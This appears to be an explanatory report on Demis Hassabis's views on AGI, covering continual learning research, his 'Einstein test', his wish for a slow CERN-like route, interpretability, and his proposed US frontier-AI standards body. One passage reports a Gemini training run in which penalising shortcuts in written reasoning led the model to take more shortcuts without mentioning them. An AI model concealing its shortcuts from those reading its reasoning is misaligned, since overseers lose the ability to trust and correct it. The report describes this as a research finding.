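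Both systems have an automatic and reliable way to tell whether an answer is right, which many real problems lack. Hassabis told Y Combinator that he looks for three things in a problem: a huge number of possible combinations, a clear objective, and either enough data or a simulator that can generate it. Go, formal proof and matrix multiplication all qualify. He told Abram that nobody had fully worked out how to run this kind of search over a model of the whole world.

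### What Hassabis still found missing

The 2017 paper listed four abilities that AI systems lacked. Most of that list has aged quickly.

| Missing in 2017 | Progress since |
|---|---|
| Intuitive physics | DeepMind's Genie 3 generates worlds that a person can explore, but in February 2026 they stayed coherent for only a minute |
| Learning from a few examples | A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions, but its original training takes trillions of words |
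| Transfer to new settings | One model can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems |
| Imagination and planning | Agents carry out day-long software tasks, but in April 2026 Hassabis still considered planning over years a weakness |

Hassabis's more recent list overlaps with this one. In the Indian Institute of Science's *FIRESIDE CHAT* (February 2026), he named creativity, continual learning, long-term planning and consistency. By consistency he means that a model good enough for an Olympiad gold medal shouldn't fail at simple mathematics when the question is worded differently. In an April interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, also transcribed by Versolexis, he added better memory. He put the chance that AGI needs further breakthroughs at about 50%, and expected any new parts to build on language models rather than replace them.

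Hassabis still appeals most directly to the brain when he discusses continual learning. A model's weights normally stay fixed once its developers release it. It can look something up, but what it finds does not change its underlying knowledge. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis compares this limitation to having a "goldfish brain". Developers work around it by putting more material into the context window, the text and other data that a model can take into account at one time. Hassabis likens the window to human working memory, which holds about seven items, whereas a context window can hold a million tokens. But a million tokens covers only about 20 minutes of video if the system records everything, and finding the relevant part takes extra processing. He would prefer something like the brain's replay of important events during sleep.

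Not everyone in the field thinks continual learning needs a new idea. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers it a major bottleneck that will take years to solve, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic.

Google researchers have tried some designs that cite the brain. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2024), in *Titans*, start from the observation that people remember surprising events better. They gave a language model an extra memory, itself a small neural network, that keeps changing while the model reads. In simplified form, the rule for each new piece of text is:

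new memory = (1 − a) × old memory − b × gradient

The gradient shows how to change the memory's weights to reduce its error on the new text. Surprising text produces a large error, so it generally changes the memory more. The number a controls how fast the memory loses old material, and b controls how strongly new material changes it. Titans could retrieve facts from inputs of more than two million tokens.

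A follow-up, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), compares current language models to patients with a form of amnesia who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Its model, Hope, has some parts that update quickly to follow the current text and others that change slowly. This resembles the division of labour between the hippocampus and the neocortex. In tests of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer of the same size.

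These results on small models are promising, but they don't show a model learning from its work for months without forgetting. The brain's role also looks similar to its role in elastic weight consolidation. Researchers drew on the brain for the idea that memory should favour surprises or work at several speeds, and on mathematical optimisation for the actual update rules.

### The Einstein test

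To test whether an AI system can produce original scientific ideas, Hassabis proposes training it only on what people knew before a great discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery itself. He has given two versions of the test. At the Indian Institute of Science, he proposed a cut-off of 1911 and asked for general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. Two months later, speaking to Y Combinator, he proposed a cut-off of 1901 and asked for Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity.

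A model with a 1911 cut-off could have several of the steps towards general relativity in its training data, because Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in their local effects. A model with the 1901 cut-off would have the puzzling experiments on light but none of Einstein's work on relativity.

Several groups have built models suitable for a test of this kind. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla described experimental findings to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report, says that the model once suggested that light breaks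 up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's explanation. It mostly failed, producing plausible phrases from the period without connecting the ideas. Another team found that its model, with a 1930 cut-off, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, probably because some of its sources were misdated.

These failures are weak evidence about the best current models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gathered 54 billion tokens of historical text for *A Language Model from 1913*, a large collection for such work, but leading models train on trillions. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that models trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial ones at writing answers that fit the period. A model could therefore fail the Einstein test because it lacks imagination or because it was trained on too little text.

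In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at DeepMind, separates three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction invents a new explanation. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but not that it could come up with those assumptions, because Einstein had too little data to reach them by induction. As a remedy, Zahavy proposes a world model that obeys physics and learns from more than text, which is close to what Hassabis and colleagues wanted in 2017.

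An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, which 张 also describes, gives this argument some support. They trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all followed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law of gravity behind its predictions, they found a different, wrong law for each system. That was one specialised model, and Mullainathan is less dismissive of the newest AI systems. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew on existing ideas.

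Hassabis told Y Combinator in April 2026 that he had not yet seen a truly major discovery by an AI. He said that solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics would be amazing, but that posing a new set that leading mathematicians considered just as deep would be harder still. Similarly, he wanted a system that could invent a game as good as Go, not only play Go. He also allowed that existing models might lack nothing, and that a sufficiently creative person might already be able to get such work out of them.

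## What would a slow, CERN-like route to AGI be, and why was it not taken?

Hassabis would have liked the field to approach AGI much more slowly. In an interview with Cleo Abram, transcribed by Versolexis, he said that ideally the best scientists would have worked together on the last stages of building it, as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and made sure they understood each step. He thought this might have taken one or two decades longer, and that a technology this important was worth the wait.

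In the meantime, people would have benefited from narrow AI, systems that do only one job. Hassabis had said something similar to *The Guardian* in 2025. *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’* (Crouse, 2025) reports that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and applied it to problems such as cancer. In *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, Abram read back to him his remark that he would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that".

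### AlphaFold as the model of narrow AI

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone, whereas finding a single shape by experiment could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In 2021, during a DeepMind meeting about a server that would take biologists' requests, Hassabis worked out that it would be easier to predict the shapes of all known proteins in advance. At ten seconds each, 200 million proteins would take one machine about 63 years, so 64 machines could finish within a year. DeepMind put the predictions in a free database, and Hassabis says that more than three million scientists now use AlphaFold.

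AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow system can bring large benefits without the risks of a general one. Cures are harder, because the shape of a protein is only one part of drug discovery. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind spun off in 2021 to work on the rest, had 18 or 19 drug programmes at the time of the Abram interview. In October 2026 it was still planning to apply for its first human trial by the end of the year, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Narrow AI could have kept producing scientific results during a slower approach to AGI, but a cure for cancer would probably have taken much longer than the *Guardian* remark suggests.

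### How the proposal changed

Hassabis has used the comparison with CERN to mean different things. In October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI safety summit, he called for a CERN for AI safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. He also wanted an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. By April 2025, according to DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025), he was calling for an international hub for AGI research, again with an oversight body like the IAEA. A year later, he told Abram that scientists would ideally build AGI itself through a project like CERN, but he did not say how anyone would hold back developers outside the project.

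That omission matters because a slow project delays AGI only if everyone else waits too. CERN can take decades over an experiment without any company selling the result first. Another proposal, for a Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), addresses this explicitly by giving all high-risk AGI research to a single international facility and making it illegal for anyone else to do it. An inspection agency like the one Hassabis wanted in 2023 and 2025 could check whether others complied with such a ban, but governments would have to agree on the ban first.

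### Why it did not happen

Hassabis urged caution before the race became public. In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told *Time* that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) recalls that Hassabis compared some people in the field to experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material.

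In Hassabis's account, ChatGPT then determined how fast the field moved. DeepMind and other laboratories had roughly equivalent systems, but they knew the systems' flaws so well, especially the tendency to make things up, that they did not expect the public to find them useful. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a kind of research experiment, and Hassabis thinks its success surprised OpenAI as much as everyone else. Google treated that success as an emergency and put him in charge of all its AI work, including consumer products. He describes what followed as a ferocious commercial race, intensified by rivalry between the United States and China.

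The international politics were also getting worse. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI safety that critics had already called weak. Hassabis said at the summit that rules for AI work only if most countries agree to them, and he compared the poor prospects for such agreement with those for climate policy, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025).

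ChatGPT's release explains the speed of the race better than the absence of a CERN-like laboratory for AGI. Before the release, governments had founded no such international laboratory for OpenAI to disrupt, and Google already owned DeepMind. Language also proved surprisingly easy for AI, which made such a laboratory harder to set up because companies had a product to sell before governments had much reason to act.

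### The case for releasing early

Hassabis also sees advantages in what happened. Competition speeds up progress, including on useful applications. The public gets to use AI only three to six months behind what laboratories have, so society can adjust in small steps instead of meeting AGI all at once. He told Abram that developers cannot fully understand their systems until millions of people have tested them, however good their internal testing is.

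If this last argument is right, a closed group of scientists could not have fully understood each step before the public had used the results, which is a problem for his ideal. The two ideas are compatible if a "step" includes a release. Developers would release a fairly weak system, study what people did with it, and only then build a stronger one. Hassabis has favoured a cautious version of this, in which specialists first try to make a model misbehave, then a small group uses it, and finally the public does.

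That only works if developers have time to apply what they learn and can recover from their mistakes. With a gap of three to six months, a laboratory already has its next model while the public is still finding faults in the last one. Some mistakes, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, are too harmful to learn from by experience.

Millions of users are good at finding errors that occur in ordinary conversation, but they are less likely to find a weakness that appears only in unusual circumstances, like the one in the Go program KataGo. When users do find a fault, they rarely learn what caused it. Early release is therefore useful alongside scientific study, but a poor substitute for it.

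### What would it take to understand a model?

Hassabis has not defined how well scientists would have to understand each step. They might need to predict what a model will do in new situations, or to explain the computation behind its behaviour. He told Perrigo that people must be able to interpret these systems and keep control of them, which suggests he wants at least some of both. The studies he coauthored on AlphaZero's chess concepts explained only a small part of a much simpler network.

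In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered its expectations. It had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside a language model. A single unit in a network may respond to several unrelated things, so a sparse autoencoder represents the network's activity as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope each item will stand for one concept.

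In March 2025 the team reported a practical test of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Simple probes that read the network's activity directly, much like those used on AlphaZero, did almost perfectly, even on types of request absent from their training data. Probes that used a few of the autoencoder's dictionary items did noticeably worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team gave autoencoders less priority, and in December 2025 it said that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks, towards methods that help with specific safety problems. This is a more modest goal than understanding each step, though it may well be a sensible use of researchers' time.

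The reasoning that current models write out is another source of evidence. It is much easier to read than the network is to decode, but it may be incomplete. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google described a training run that accidentally penalised the model for shortcuts in its written reasoning. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

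A model can avoid a penalty of this kind by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training rewards both. Google gives the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That reasoning can still be useful evidence, but developers can't judge how far to trust it without knowing how they trained the model.

*Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, suggests that AGI may emerge from societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. Scientists would then have to study how the agents affect one another as well as how each model works.

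### The July 2026 essay

By July 2026 Hassabis was proposing something much faster to set up. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that progress at the frontier was "outpacing our understanding of the technology". He proposed that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts. The body would work roughly like this:

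1. It sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks. Any model that reaches them counts as a frontier model, whichever country it comes from and whether or not its developer lets others download the weights.
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily.
3. The body and federal agencies test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception.
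4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

The body would update the tests perhaps every three months. It would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

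A month of testing is much less than an extra decade or two of research. The tests could show that a model has a dangerous ability without anyone understanding how the model works. They would also come late, since a company can use a model internally before releasing it. In May, Hassabis said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on systems that speed up their own development. This could happen entirely before release. The power to coordinate a slowdown comes closest to his original idea, but the essay does not say what would trigger one or how the body would enforce it.

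The proposal has a practical advantage over a new CERN because one government can start it. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* objects that China has no obvious reason to follow an American standards body. Hassabis can reply that Chinese developers would need the body's approval to release frontier models in the American market, and that he hopes it will lead to international standards. That reply doesn't cover models used only in China. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a stronger regulator, modelled on the American aviation authority and able to block unsafe models.

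### What came of it by December 2026

Hassabis wanted the standards body running before the end of the year, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. One reason was that the US government had recently used an export order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, with no established procedure for releasing them. He stepped down as chief executive in August and used the move away from daily management to press for independent oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026).

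On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in early December that six companies, including Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

Hassabis's essay included outside auditors, but they would assist a standards body with its own experts, computing power and secret tests. Under the accord, the companies hire the auditors themselves. This may turn out to be a first step towards the kind of body he wants, but there is no clear evidence that his essay led to the accord.

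Meanwhile, Hassabis expected AGI sooner and sooner. The table combines forecasts from Perrigo, 澎湃新闻 and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026).

| Date | His forecast for AGI | Implied years |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Perhaps five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | 50% chance by the end of the decade | By about 2030 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | About 2029–2031 |
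| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Adding one or two decades to the latest forecast would put AGI somewhere between 2038 and 2049.

In the same October interview, with *The Wall Street Journal*, Hassabis warned against rushing to legislate before people understand the technology. 澎湃新闻 reports his view that this almost inevitably produces the wrong regulation, which is worse than none. His standards body reflects that caution, since its tests would become compulsory only after they had been shown to work. But the warning is harder to square with his own forecasts. If progress is outpacing understanding and AGI is two or three years away, a government that waits until it understands AI may still be waiting when AGI arrives. It would be more useful to ask which rules make sense even when understanding is poor, and pre-release testing is a reasonable candidate.

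### Objections to the CERN comparison

CERN had a different task from an AGI project and faced much less competition. After the Second World War, Niels Bohr and other leading physicists lobbied governments to create a joint laboratory as part of an effort to rebuild European science, according to a Chatham House study of "CERN for AI" proposals. European governments founded it in 1954. Private companies already employ most of the scientists and own most of the computers needed for AGI, and they have strong reasons to keep them. CERN publishes its results, whereas an AGI project might have to keep some work secret to prevent misuse.

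Physicists at CERN also knew what they were looking for when they detected the Higgs boson in 2012, because theorists had predicted it almost half a century earlier. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a larger model will be able to do. Hassabis could answer that this is why he wanted more time, and that he was comparing how researchers work, not what they study. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a blueprint for a CERN-like AI institution. But CERN's history shows only that governments can share the cost of research, not that they can stop others from going faster.

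A single AGI project would also concentrate much power. Whoever controlled it might control the most capable technology in the world, and no rival laboratory would exist to expose its mistakes or offer an alternative. Hassabis said in Paris that AI was too important for one set of people to work on, and that governments, companies, academics and civil society all had to take part. Broad membership would help, but the members would still need real power over the project's managers. The present race already concentrates power in a few companies. Competition at least gives people a choice between them, though development would be easier to stop under a joint project.

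The most personal objection is that Hassabis helped start the race he regrets. He founded DeepMind to build AGI and sold it to Google, one of the world's richest companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who went on to lead OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Fear of Google was therefore part of the reason for founding OpenAI. Google also promised when it bought DeepMind that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, but it has since dropped that promise. Hassabis told Perrigo that he had not compromised, because the world had become more dangerous and similar technology was now widely available.

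Hassabis's general defence is that he is a "pragmatic engineer" who has to deal with the world as it is. He argues that if DeepMind had stopped, OpenAI and others would have carried on, and a cautious scientist would have had less influence. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause if all the other major AI companies agreed to one, and he answered, "I think so." His argument is a reasonable defence of not stopping alone, but the head of any other leading laboratory could say the same, and the race would continue even if all of them were sincere.
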